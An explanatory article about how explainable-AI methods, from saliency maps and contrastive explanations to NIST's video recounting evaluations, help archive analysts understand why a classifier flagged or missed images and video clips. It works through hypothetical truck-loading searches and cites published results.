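# Explaining to analysts why a classifier flagged or omitted items in a large multimedia archive

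## What analysts need from a system that recommends items

Some archives of video, images and written records hold far more than their staff could ever view. Analysts who search them depend on a classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to separate items that show a particular thing from items that do not. The system flags the items it recommends the analyst look at, and the analyst normally never learns which items it passed over. It can make two kinds of error: false alarms, which are flagged items that do not show what the analyst is looking for, and misses, which are unflagged items that do.

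Explainable AI is an old branch of research that tries to explain such outputs to people. Early expert systems reasoned logically with symbols that people could more or less read, so the list of inference steps could serve as an explanation. Classifiers that learn their own internal representations from data have since replaced most of those systems because they work better, but they don't produce a comparable list of steps.

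### The problem as DARPA set it out

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, described this kind of analyst work in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals. One of the call's two test areas was classifying events of interest in mixed collections of video, images and structured data. Analysts receive recommendations from algorithms and must decide which items to pursue with more resources and which to report as supporting evidence. They also prune false alarms, watch for model drift, and work out whether each item supports or contradicts the hypotheses they are weighing. DARPA expected good explanations to help with all of these tasks.

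These jobs call for different explanations. To prune a false alarm, an analyst needs the reason for one flag. Model drift is a loss of accuracy as incoming material becomes less like the material the classifier learned from, through changes such as new cameras, snow on the ground, or a make of truck that the training examples lacked. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) calls this concept drift. The reason for a single flag will rarely reveal drift, which an analyst would notice, if at all, from how the reasons change over weeks. Helping an analyst test a hypothesis is harder still, because a correct flag can be worthless as evidence. For example, a clip of a truck loading at a depot in April does not show whether the depot closed in May. The most useful evidence may be footage of an empty yard, which a classifier for truck loading is not designed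 to flag.

DARPA also wanted test problems that combine video with other data and in which the explanation is "not obvious in the video alone". An analyst who has watched a clip already knows that it contains a truck, so it is more useful to tell her that the system matched the clip with a delivery record for the same gate at the same hour, which she could not have seen in the video.

This account of the analyst's work mentions false alarms but not misses. A year later, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a slide presentation by the programme's manager (Gunning, 2017), illustrated the problem with a video of two trucks performing a loading activity and listed "Why not something else?" among users' questions. But the caption for the analyst's case reads "Explains why/why not for recommended items". Read literally, that covers reasons for and against items the system recommended, but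 not items it omitted. The programme started in May 2017 with eleven teams building explainable systems, which DARPA planned to judge by experiments with users.

### From file to flag

Most archive search systems follow similar steps. Tracing one clip through them shows the many separate reasons it might or might not be flagged.

The process begins with ingest, when software copies files into the archive, converts them to a common format and stores any accompanying details, such as the camera, place and time. Corrupt files and files on disks that nobody loaded don't get past this step. The system then divides long recordings into clips, either at fixed lengths or where the picture changes abruptly. A cut in the wrong place can leave a parked truck in one clip and people carrying boxes in the next, so neither clip shows the truck being loaded.

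Next the system turns each clip into numbers, using either detectors or embeddings. A detector is a classifier for one named thing, such as a truck or a person carrying something, and it outputs a number for how strongly the clip matches. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item, and similar items have embeddings that are close together. The system also computes an embedding for the analyst's query, which can be a sentence or a sample clip, and measures how close each clip's embedding is to it. Embeddings work with almost any query, while detectors cover only what they were trained to find, but the individual numbers in an embedding have no names, so it is harder to explain why a clip matched.

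The system combines these numbers into a single score for the clip. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for the truck detector, 0.3 for the carrying detector and 0.2 for a match in the audio. A clip that gets 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 on them has a score of 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65.

Filters remove clips regardless of score if they have the wrong date or region, nearly duplicate another clip, or contain material the analyst isn't cleared to see. Many systems apply these filters before scoring to save computing time. Some systems then flag each remaining clip whose score reaches a set threshold. The example clip passes at a threshold of 0.6. Other systems rank the clips and return the top few hundred, so a clip can drop out because others scored higher, even if the clip itself hasn't changed.

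The display comes last. It shows perhaps fifty thumbnails per page, so analysts may never see a flagged clip on page nine.

### A search in numbers

In a hypothetical archive of 100,000 clips, 200 show a truck being loaded. The system flags 80% of those 200 and 1% of the other 99,800.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a truck being loaded | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Shows something else | 998 | 98,802 | 99,800 |
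| Total | 1,158 | 98,842 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of relevant items that the system flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are relevant, here 160 of 1,158, or about 14%. The analyst opens roughly seven clips for each real loading, and the system never shows her the other 40 loadings.

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds small, and the low precision comes from the rarity of the event. If *p* is the share of relevant clips in the archive, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

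precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When *p* is 0.002, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. If the same classifier searched an archive with 2,000 loadings instead of 200, precision would rise to about 62%. Precision measured on one collection is therefore a poor guide to precision on another, which is a problem for anyone who buys a system based on its test results.

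Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose a stricter setting cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.2% and recall to 60%. The system then flags 120 real loadings and about 200 false ones. Precision rises to 37.5%, and the misses double to 80. Someone chose that setting, and analysts need to know what they miss because of it. Designers at IBM interviewed for *Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) made a similar point. They saw the balance between precision and recall as a deliberate limitation that users should hear about because it may change what they do. One observed that doctors tolerate many false alarms because a missed tumour can change a patient's life.

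The table also shows the limits of explaining flags. Knowing why each clip was flagged may help the analyst sort the 160 good clips from the 998 bad ones, which would take about 19 hours at a minute a clip. It cannot help the analyst find the 40 good clips that the classifier did not flag. Viewing all the unflagged clips at the same pace would take over 1,600 hours.

### "Why this item?" and "why not that one?"

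A why explanation describes what led the system to flag an item, and a why-not explanation describes what kept an item, or a kind of item, out of the results. The two are alike in one respect, since people who ask "why" usually have an alternative in mind. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, concluded that people ask why one thing happened rather than another, or "Why P rather than Q?" The philosopher Peter Lipton called P the fact and Q the foil, which is the outcome the questioner expected instead.

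Whether an answer is good depends on the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind, which often goes unstated. In Miller's example, "Because she was hot" answers "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well.

Miller also reports Van Bouwel and Weber's classification of contrasts, which applies well to archives. An analyst may contrast two outcomes for one item (why did the system flag this clip rather than omit it?), two items (why did it flag this clip but not that one from the same yard?), or two times (why did it flag this clip in March but not in June?). The contrast over time is the most likely to reveal drift or an unannounced model update.

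For a single clip, the foil is "not flagged", which is a poor foil. Lipton argued that answering "Why P rather than not-P?" amounts to giving all the causes of P, which is more than anyone can use. Comparing the clip with an unflagged one narrows the explanation, provided the two are similar enough for the differences to stand out. If both show a truck at the same gate but only the flagged clip shows people carrying boxes, the explanation can be limited to the boxes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) separates contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which identify the smallest change in the input that would alter the outcome. These two kinds of explanation are nearly the same when there are only two possible outcomes, as with a flag.

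The right answer to a why-not question is sometimes about the limits of the system or the archive rather than the item. In a dialogue invented by Miller, a user asks why a program labelled an image as a spider and not as an octopus, which can also have eight legs. The answer is that the program classifies only arthropods. Similarly, an analyst who wonders where the forklifts are may need to know that the system has no forklift detector, or that the archive has no footage from the relevant gate.

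Repeating the score is not an adequate explanation either. Miller interprets the evidence as showing that probabilities help people less than causes do, and the IBM designers repeatedly dismissed confidence scores because users did not know what to do with them.

Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 design practitioners across IBM's product lines, using cards with typical user questions to guide the conversation, and collected 170 user questions. Questions about a particular output often ranked at the top and came up for every product, typically after a surprising result. The practitioners' common difficulty was that the available methods explained why a system produced a result but not why it didn't produce a different one. Several worked on text classifiers that highlight the keywords behind a prediction, and found that the highlights could not explain an error. Another had tried LIME, a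 widely used method that lists the features that counted most towards a prediction. It could identify a garment's boot cut as the reason for poor expected sales, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better.

The researchers suggest that the difficulty arises because the outcome the user expected is often not explicitly available to the model. Software can compute what contributed to the score of 0.65, but it has no record of what the analyst had hoped to see.

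The interviews are limited evidence of what users wanted, because the informants were designers speaking for their users, all at one company. The study also merged "why" and "why not" into one card, so the card's high ranking cannot show how much users wanted "why not" answered by itself. Miller does cite user studies by Lim and Dey in which people commonly asked "why not" of context-aware applications. The complaint also reflects the state of the field in 2020. Methods for contrastive and counterfactual explanation existed then, and Liao and colleagues list several that can answer a why-not question, but they were new and few commercial products had them. Another limit has less to do with when the study was done. Every method on that list explains a model or one of its predictions, so none would reveal that a date filter removed the clip before the model scored it.

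### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can also answer the right question and still be untrue. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which report what actually determined the system's output. Researchers often conflate these qualities, but an explanation can have either one without the other.

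Different models can give the same two images similar embeddings for different reasons. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) traced which parts of two photographs of garbage trucks made their embeddings similar in several models. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's reactions.) For CLIP, a model that learned by matching images with text, part of the similarity came from a text logo in the lower left corner of both pictures. Two other models, SimCLR and BarlowTwins, relied on the truck.

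Suppose an archive displays the reason "both items show a garbage truck". The analyst sees two garbage trucks and accepts it. The reason is equally plausible whether the search uses SimCLR or CLIP, but it is faithful only for SimCLR. It omits that CLIP also matched the logo in both pictures, so the analyst has no warning that the search may favour other pictures with the same logo, whatever they show.

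Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when a decision has legal consequences. For example, a judge might read a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the reasons given with it for the actual basis of the prediction. An analyst who signs a report faces a similar risk, because the blame would fall on her and "not the algorithm", in words Gunning recalled for TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019).

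Asking analysts whether an explanation seems right does not test whether it is faithful to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that someone who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better decisions by analysts do not prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would perform better, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output. A more direct check is to erase the part of the item that the explanation identifies and run the model again. If the explanation attributes the similarity to a truck, but blanking out the truck hardly changes the similarity, the explanation was wrong.

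No explanation passes such checks on every input, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose judging faithfulness by degree, which may vary by task and kind of input. In an archive, explanations could be faithful for daylight footage of trucks but unfaithful for any frame with writing in it.

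## Showing what in an image led to the flag

A saliency map marks the regions of an image that most affected the classifier's score. It is a common way to explain why an image was flagged, and usually appears as a coloured layer over the image, with red where the effect was greatest. Software can make a map by hiding parts of the image and recording how the score changes, or by tracing the score back through the classifier's internal calculations. For a video clip, it is simplest to map a single frame.

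### Maps made by hiding parts of the image

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018), partly funded by the DARPA programme, proposed a masking method of the same name. The method covers random parts of the image, records the classifier's score for what remains, and repeats this thousands of times. Each region's value is the average score over the masks that left it visible.

Four masks are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a frame has four cells, where A shows a truck, B shows a person carrying a box, C shows a gate and D shows bare ground.

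| Visible cells | Score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 |
| C and D | 0.1 |
| A and C | 0.7 |
| B and D | 0.2 |

Two masks leave A visible, with scores of 0.8 and 0.7, so A's value is 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.50 for B, 0.40 for C and 0.15 for D.

These values are average scores, not shares of the score. B's 0.50 is barely above the 0.45 average over all four masks, and most of it comes from one mask that also left the truck visible. Only the comparison between cells is informative, and with so few masks even that depends on which cells happened to be shown together. No mask here shows A with D, or B with C.

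In symbols, let *f* be the classifier's score, *I* the image, and *M* a random mask that is 1 where a pixel stays visible and 0 where it doesn't. The value of pixel λ is

S(λ) = E[ *f*(*I* ⊙ *M*) | *M*(λ) = 1 ],

where ⊙ multiplies the image by the mask pixel by pixel, and E is the average over masks.

Hiding individual pixels at random would make the score jump erratically, and there are far too many possible combinations to sample well. RISE therefore draws each mask on a coarse grid, 7 cells by 7 in the original experiments, and hides each cell with probability one half. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image, softening the edges of the cells, then shifts it by a random distance so cell borders fall in different places. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one classifier and 8,000 for another.

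In one example, a classifier reported a cow in a photograph of sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted a black sheep, and the researchers suspected that the training data had few black sheep. A reason like that could help an analyst who is pruning false alarms decide which other flags to doubt.

RISE only needs to submit images and read scores, so an archive can use it on a system whose vendor won't reveal the internals. It is slow, and its maps sometimes include specks of irrelevant background, especially when the objects in an image vary in size.

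### Maps made by tracing the score back

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a well-known alternative for convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. The last convolutional layer outputs a stack of coarse grids, each responding to a different visual pattern. For each grid, Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the score, which is how much the score would change if the numbers in the grid changed slightly. It then multiplies each grid by its average gradient and adds the results, so the patterns that raise the score most get the most weight.

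Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internals, but it is much faster than RISE. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports times of 6.24 seconds per image for RISE and 0.011 seconds for Grad-CAM on the same graphics card. At those speeds, mapping one frame from each of the 1,158 flagged clips in the hypothetical truck search would take two hours with RISE and 13 seconds with Grad-CAM.

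The two methods also differ in that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, while masking measures the effect of removing something. If a score is already close to its maximum, small changes to the truck may hardly affect it, even though removing the truck would make the score fall sharply.

### Detectors and query images

An object detector outputs many boxes, each with a position and a set of label probabilities, so it has no single score to average. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020) adapted RISE to detectors in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, and called the method D-RISE. The user chooses a box to explain. After each masking, D-RISE compares that box with every box the detector now proposes, and scores the mask by how closely the best match resembles the chosen box.

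The match score is the product of up to three numbers: how much the boxes overlap, how similar their label probabilities are, and, for detectors that report it, the confidence that the box contains any object. For example, an overlap of 0.8, a label similarity of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.5 give 0.36. Multiplying the numbers gives a box in the wrong place a low score even if its label is right.

The maps showed that detectors often use evidence outside an object's bounding box. For example, a tap helped one detector find a sink, and ski poles helped with finding skis. In an archive, a truck detector might similarly depend on the loading dock. Analysts would want to know this before searching footage of open roads, where the detector might miss trucks.

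D-RISE can also help explain why a detector missed an object. In one photograph the detector missed a backpack, but the map for the missing box still highlighted the straps. The researchers took this to mean that the network had found useful features but failed to detect the backpack at a later step. An empty map would suggest that the network had never learned those features.

With 5,000 masks, D-RISE took about 70 seconds per image for one detector and 170 for another, on 2020 hardware. Even at the faster rate, 1,158 frames would take more than 22 hours, longer than the 19 hours an analyst would need to view the clips. It therefore makes sense to generate these maps only on request, for flags that an analyst already doubts.

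When the query is itself an image, the score is the similarity between its embedding and that of the retrieved image. The software can still use masking by hiding part of the retrieved image, computing a new embedding and recording how far the similarity falls. *CheXtriev* (2026), a search system for chest X-rays, masks predefined anatomical regions instead of random patches. This takes far fewer masks, and each region already has a name a doctor would use. An archive could mask vehicles, people and signs in the same way if it had a detector to outline them.

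*Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (2019) divides the similarity score among image regions so that the regional values add up to the total. This lets a user rank results by one region's contribution, for example to find landmarks with similar archways. If an analyst searching for a truck found that a logo contributed most of a match's score, they could rank the results again using only the truck's region.

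Free software exists for both kinds of search. *Understanding AI with Saliency Maps* (2022), from Kitware, describes the Explainable AI Toolkit (XAITK), which the company led the work to create under the DARPA programme. The programme ended in 2021, but the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has since supported the toolkit's saliency package. XAITK's listed tasks include image classification, image similarity, object detection and reinforcement learning. The toolkit treats the model as a black box, so an archive mainly has to convert its data into the expected format. OpenTeams' *XAITK Tutorial* runs the package's version of D-RISE and introduces its settings, including the number of masks and what fills the hidden areas. These settings affect the map, so two analysts who use different ones may get different reasons for the same flag.

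### Matching text to images

Many archives now let analysts type a description and use CLIP or a successor such as SigLIP-2 to compare it with each image. In principle, masking and gradients also work with these models, but Zhao and colleagues found that the standard methods worked badly on CLIP. In their examples, RISE gave the worst-looking maps and Grad-CAM highlighted unrelated spots. They were comparing these methods with their own, and they judged RISE only by eye, but they also measured their method against Grad-CAM.

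Their method, Grad-ECLIP, fits the way CLIP usually works. CLIP divides the image into patches, and in its last layer an operation called attention gathers information from the patches into one summary, which becomes the embedding. Grad-ECLIP estimates how much each patch's contribution to the summary raised the match with the text. For patch *i*, the value is

H*ᵢ* = max(0, Σ*c* *w*c λ*ᵢ* *v*ic),

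where *v*ic is the patch's number on feature *c*, *w*c is the gradient of the match with respect to that feature of the summary, and λ*ᵢ* measures how closely the patch relates to the summary. Because the formula replaces negative values with zero, the map omits any region that counted against the match. It can help explain why an image scored highly but not what held its score down.

The same calculation gives a value for each word in the query, and mapping the words separately can reveal a partial match. When the researchers entered "white horse" for a picture without a white horse, the map highlighted the horses anyway, but the map for "white" alone highlighted nothing. An analyst who searches for "red truck" and gets a blue one may see a convincing map for the whole phrase, and should check the map for "red" alone.

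*InfoCIR* (2026) builds an adapted version of Grad-ECLIP into an image-search tool whose queries combine a picture with text. After a search, the user can overlay a heat map on any result, see which query words relate to the highlighted regions, and reword the query. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) uses gradient maps more cautiously. It includes them mainly to illustrate searches with long descriptions, and relies on other measurements to describe how the search behaves.

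Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* that one value per region cannot faithfully explain a match between text and an image, because the score depends on combinations of words and regions. Their method, FIxLIP, hides random words and image patches together, then finds the values for each word, patch and pair that best reproduce the resulting scores.

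A pair's value measures what two parts contribute together beyond what they contribute separately. Suppose the similarity is 0.30 with everything visible, 0.20 without the word "truck", 0.18 without the truck in the picture, and 0.17 without either. The pair's value is 0.30 − 0.20 − 0.18 + 0.17 = 0.09, which is positive, so the word and the region match each other. FIxLIP in effect averages differences like this one over many masks.

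Because CLIP processes text and images separately, 100 masked images and 100 masked sentences give 10,000 scores from only 200 runs. The output is harder to manage because a common version of CLIP, with 196 image patches and 30 pieces of text, has 25,425 possible pairs. FIxLIP may therefore keep only the most influential parts or only the pairs that link text to image. Baniecki and colleagues report that pairwise methods outperform ordinary maps on two standard image collections. An analyst would still need a display that shows the pairs for one word at a time.

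*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) also treats pairs of words and image patches as necessary for explaining CLIP's score. It uses Integrated Jacobians, a method that traces the score back through the model's internals to these pairs.

Another option is a search that also locates the matching object. *ObjEmbed* (2026) presents a model that makes embeddings for individual objects and draws a box around the one that matches the query. In three searches for small objects, it ranked the right image first, while a leading model with one embedding per image failed to retrieve it. These cases were chosen to illustrate the difference, so they don't show how often it matters. But a single embedding does tend to miss objects like a truck in the corner of a wide shot.

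### Similar examples and named concepts

A map shows where the evidence is, which isn't always what the analyst needs to know. A system can also show the training examples most like the flagged image, or list scores for named concepts.

The software finds similar examples by comparing the flagged image's embedding with those of the labelled training images, and it displays the closest. Suppose an analyst opens a false alarm, an empty yard at dusk, and the five closest training images are all dusk scenes with trucks. She would suspect that the classifier had learned to associate trucks with the light. A map would be little help, because the dusk light covers the whole frame.

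The closest training examples can also reveal bad labels, such as a parked truck marked as "loading". If none of them looks like the flagged image, the archive may be drifting away from the training data. But closeness shows only that the model represents two images similarly, not that the training example caused the flagged image's score. Establishing that would require retraining the classifier without the example, or estimating the result of doing so.

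Concept scores suit questions about what something is or what is happening. In the earlier weighted sum, the truck detector contributed 0.45 of the clip's 0.65 and the carrying detector 0.18. The system calculates the score by adding these numbers, so the list accurately reflects that calculation and shows that carrying mattered less than the truck. It doesn't explain why the truck detector's output was so high, and a map of that detector would be the natural next step.

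An embedding does not come with named concepts, so software has to add them afterwards. *Why do These Match?* (2019) trained a second network to recognise attributes in images, leaving the similarity model unchanged. It then chose an attribute partly by how closely the attribute's location in the image resembled the saliency map for the match. This gives the analyst a word as well as a region, but the word may be plausible and still not describe what the similarity model used. A truck's colour, make and lettering, for example, all occupy the same place, so the analyst cannot tell from the overlap which of them the model used.

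A map is still the best of these explanations for a small object in a crowded frame, because a word or a set of examples would not show the analyst where to look.

### Checking a map

A deletion curve is a gradual version of the erasure check described earlier. Software removes parts of the image, starting with those the map ranked highest, and plots the score after each removal. In the four-cell frame, suppose the full image scores 0.9. Removing A, B, C and D in that order gives 0.3, 0.1, 0.05 and 0, and the average of the five scores is 0.27. Removing them in the opposite order gives 0.88, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, for an average of about 0.64. The lower average is better because it means the cells the map ranked highest did support the score.

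An insertion curve starts with a blank or blurred image and restores the most important parts first, so a higher average score is better. The two curves roughly test necessity and sufficiency. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) includes both in its formal definition of an explanation.

On one standard classifier, RISE did modestly better than Grad-CAM, with a lower deletion score (0.108 against 0.123) and a higher insertion score (0.727 against 0.677). The test may favour RISE because RISE makes its maps by hiding parts of images.

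Zhao and colleagues applied the test to search. They removed or restored parts of photographs according to each map, and measured how often a caption retrieved its own photograph first. A better map should lower this rate when parts are removed and raise it when they are restored. With removal, the average rate was 0.125 for Grad-ECLIP and 0.172 for Grad-CAM. With restoration, it was 0.158 for Grad-ECLIP and 0.103 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did worse both times, so a method that works on ordinary classifiers may not work on an archive's text search.

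A weakness of both curves is that partly erased images look unlike anything in the training data. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that restoring an oval region on a plain background may make a classifier report a balloon, so they restore parts onto a blurred copy of the image. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in small blurred areas from their surroundings. FIxLIP has a setting that leaves most of the image and text visible, to keep the altered inputs closer to the training data.

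A different test checks whether a map depends on what the classifier learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and made new maps as they went. This erases what the network learned, so the maps should change. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back, stayed almost the same, as did maps from its combination with Grad-CAM.

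The researchers also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Some methods still produced maps that highlighted most of a handwritten digit, which a person could easily mistake for a sensible reason. The maps that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that outlines shapes, and the outline of a truck looks like a good explanation for "truck" whatever the classifier did.

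Different measures of how much a map changed can give conflicting results, and those results may not match what a person sees. With Integrated Gradients, another common method, the outline of a bird was still visible after the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. One measure of similarity between the maps stayed high, but another, which distinguishes pixels that counted for the label from those that counted against it, fell to zero almost immediately.

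*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results on the randomised-weights test depend on the task. On tasks designed to control for this, where each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation also passed. A method that fails on one collection of images may therefore pass on another, so an archive would do better to run the test on its own footage. The test has remained in use. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues report that D-RISE passed it, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer type of image classifier. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model; the map may still be wrong. The test also requires access to the weights, so customers with a closed system would have to ask the vendor to run it.

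### When the right object is highlighted for the wrong reason

Researchers often score maps with the pointing game, which counts a hit when the strongest point on the map falls on the object. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) uses a version of it on CLIP, SigLIP-2 and another recent model. The score measures how well the map agrees with people about where the object is. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko give the example of a classifier that recognises cars partly by the road. A faithful map would highlight the road and score lower as a result.

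In the opposite case, the map covers the truck, but the classifier is responding to a different property of the truck than the analyst assumes. This is more dangerous for her because nothing looks wrong. Zhao and colleagues compared CLIP's maps for "banana" on different kinds of picture. The yellow areas mattered most in a photograph and a coloured drawing, and the curve mattered most in a pencil sketch. They inferred that CLIP relies more on colour than on shape when both are present. The photograph alone could not have shown this, because the yellow area and the banana are in the same place.

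The logo that affected CLIP's comparison of two garbage trucks was in a corner of each picture, so a map could separate it from the trucks. If the logo had been on the trucks' doors, a map would have highlighted the doors, and most people would have taken that as evidence that the model had recognised a truck.

Maps also don't show how pieces of evidence combine. Suppose a classifier gives 0.9 if it finds either a truck or a depot sign, and 0.1 otherwise. If an image contains both, covering one at a time doesn't change the score, so a map made that way, as in *CheXtriev*, would show neither. RISE sometimes covers both. If each is visible half the time, the average score is 0.7, and it rises to 0.9 when the truck is visible. If the classifier instead needs both the truck and the sign to give 0.9, the average is 0.3, and it rises to 0.5 when the truck is visible. Both increases are 0.2, so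 the two maps would look the same after the usual scaling of colours. Pairwise values would distinguish them, at −0.8 for "either" and +0.8 for "both".

Planting a false clue can test whether a method catches such problems. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues put a blue dot at the corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box in a training set, then trained a detector on those images. When they moved the dot elsewhere in test images, it could make the detector report a hydrant in empty background, and D-RISE correctly highlighted the dot. D-RISE could expose the false clue because the dot was separate from any hydrant.

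To find which feature of the object itself led to the flag, the analyst has to change one property at a time and score each edited image, or counterfactual. If blanking the lettering on a truck lowers its score from 0.65 to 0.40 but repainting the truck lowers it only to 0.64, the classifier was relying on the lettering. With a threshold of 0.6, the truck would not have been flagged without the lettering.

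## Showing the evidence for an event in a video

A saliency map of one frame can show that a truck affected a classifier's score, but loading a truck happens over many frames. In a single frame, a man holding a box beside an open truck could be loading or unloading it. To understand why a system flagged a clip, an analyst needs to know when the evidence appears as well as where. Some of the evidence may be in the audio, such as a reversing alarm or a driver naming the depot.

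The evidence can also be brief. Many systems save time by analysing only a sample of frames. A system that takes one frame every two seconds has a one-in-four chance of catching a half-second glimpse of a number plate. If it misses the plate, the plate can't be part of any explanation, because it never affected the score. Other evidence is spread across the video, as when the truck arrives in the first ten seconds and the boxes appear a minute later.

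A 2013 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives some idea of how much sound and writing contribute. Teams searched for events using each kind of evidence separately. *TRECVID 2013* (Over, Fiscus and colleagues, 2013) reports the results as mean average precision, which is higher when a system ranks relevant clips near the top. On ten events that the teams had not seen in advance, a system from Raytheon BBN Technologies scored 35.9% using all the evidence together. It scored 27.2% with pictures alone, 15.4% with sounds other than speech, 8.4% with speech and 5.1% with on-screen text. Pictures contributed the most, but an explanation that showed only pictures would omit whatever raised the score from 27.2% to 35.9%.

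### NIST's recounting evaluations

NIST called this kind of explanation a recounting, a list of the evidence for an event in a video, with each piece described and located in time. It evaluated recountings from 2012 to 2014 in TRECVID, its annual tests of video search. Teams built detectors for events such as rock climbing, changing a tyre or holding a town hall meeting. In 2012 and 2013 they ran the detectors on about 98,000 internet clips, totalling 3,722 hours, and their systems then had to produce recountings for the clips they flagged.

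The 2012 pilot used text only. Under NIST's *TRECVID Multimedia Event Recounting (MER) Evaluation Plan* (2012), each recounting listed observations of people, objects, activities, scenes, words or other sounds. Teams had to describe each observation, and NIST encouraged them to add its time, its position in the frame and the system's confidence. Over, Fiscus and colleagues (2013) explain in *TRECVID 2012* that a description could state only what was observable, such as "red Camry", or include an inference, such as "the getaway vehicle". An analyst would want to keep the two kinds of description separate, because "getaway vehicle" assumes a crime that she may still be trying to establish.

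The judges, who included experienced video analysts, first read each recounting without seeing the clip and tried to name which of five events it described (a guess would be right 20% of the time). They then tried to match six clips of the same event with their recountings (a guess would be right one time in six). The second task needs more specific evidence, because "hammer, wall, person" points to home renovation but probably fits most renovation clips. In *TRECVID 2012 GENIE* (2012), Kitware's team called its own results promising for telling events apart but said that telling clips apart needed more work.

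Every clip in the pilot contained its event, so the pilot could not show whether recountings help people spot false alarms. In one of the two sets of clips, teams had to submit recountings even for clips their systems would not have flagged, so a recounting could score well without explaining a flag.

NIST's *TRECVID 2013 Multimedia Event Recounting (MER) Evaluation Plan* (2013) brought the task closer to the analyst's job, with the stated purpose of helping a user "rapidly and accurately identify events" in the clips a system returned. Each piece of evidence now had a description, confidence and importance scores, a position in the order of presentation, and a source, which could be video, visible text, speech or other sound. It also had one or more snippets, which were excerpts with start and end times and, for anything visible, boxes marking where it appeared.

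Judges read the descriptions, played the snippets and decided whether the clip contained the event. NIST calculated two main measures:

accuracy = correctly classified clips / clips assessed

review time = time spent judging the recountings / total length of the clips

Judges also graded how well each description matched its snippets, from 0 (fails) to 4 (excellent). They could answer that they couldn't tell whether the clip showed the event. That answer counted against accuracy if they blamed the recounting, but NIST left the clip out if they blamed NIST's definition of the event.

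For each of ten events, NIST chose four clips that contained the event and two false alarms, preferring clips that every system had flagged (Fiscus, Sanders and colleagues, 2013, *Multimedia Event Detection and Multimedia Event Recounting Tasks*). Ten judges each assessed about three recountings per team and event, so each recounting received about five judgments. NIST charted the results, and the SRI International (2013) and Raytheon BBN Technologies (2013) teams gave exact figures for their systems.

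| | SRI International | Raytheon BBN Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 64.1% | 64.96% |
| Review time, as a share of clip length | 41.83% | 50.59% |
| Description score, from 0 to 4 | 2.53 | 1.78 |

Natarajan, Wu and colleagues (2013) instead give the BBN system's review time as 52.83% in *Bbn Viser Trecvid 2013 Multimedia Event Detection And Multimedia Event Recounting Systems*.

Both accuracy scores are lower than the 67% a judge would have got by saying yes every time, since yes was the right answer for four clips in six. The recountings may still be useful, because "can't tell" answers counted as errors and the average system had recountings for only about 55 of the 60 clips. But the scores give little reason to think that the judges could reliably pick out false alarms from the recounting alone.

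The time savings were more substantial. At SRI's rate of 42% of a clip's length, reviewing the 1,158 one-minute clips in the hypothetical truck search would take about 8 hours instead of 19. The actual saving would probably be smaller. Clips in NIST's collection averaged about 2.3 minutes, so reviewing one took nearly a minute on average, and the part of that time used for reading and deciding doesn't shrink with the clip. NIST also compared review time with the full length of the clips, but analysts can fast-forward.

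SRI's descriptions scored highest, but its accuracy was almost the same as BBN's. Better wording may not have helped judges much if they could play the snippets anyway. Two systems are too few to settle this, and NIST didn't find a clear answer across all the teams. Over and colleagues plotted the three measures against one another and warned that any patterns might be "just the eye playing tricks".

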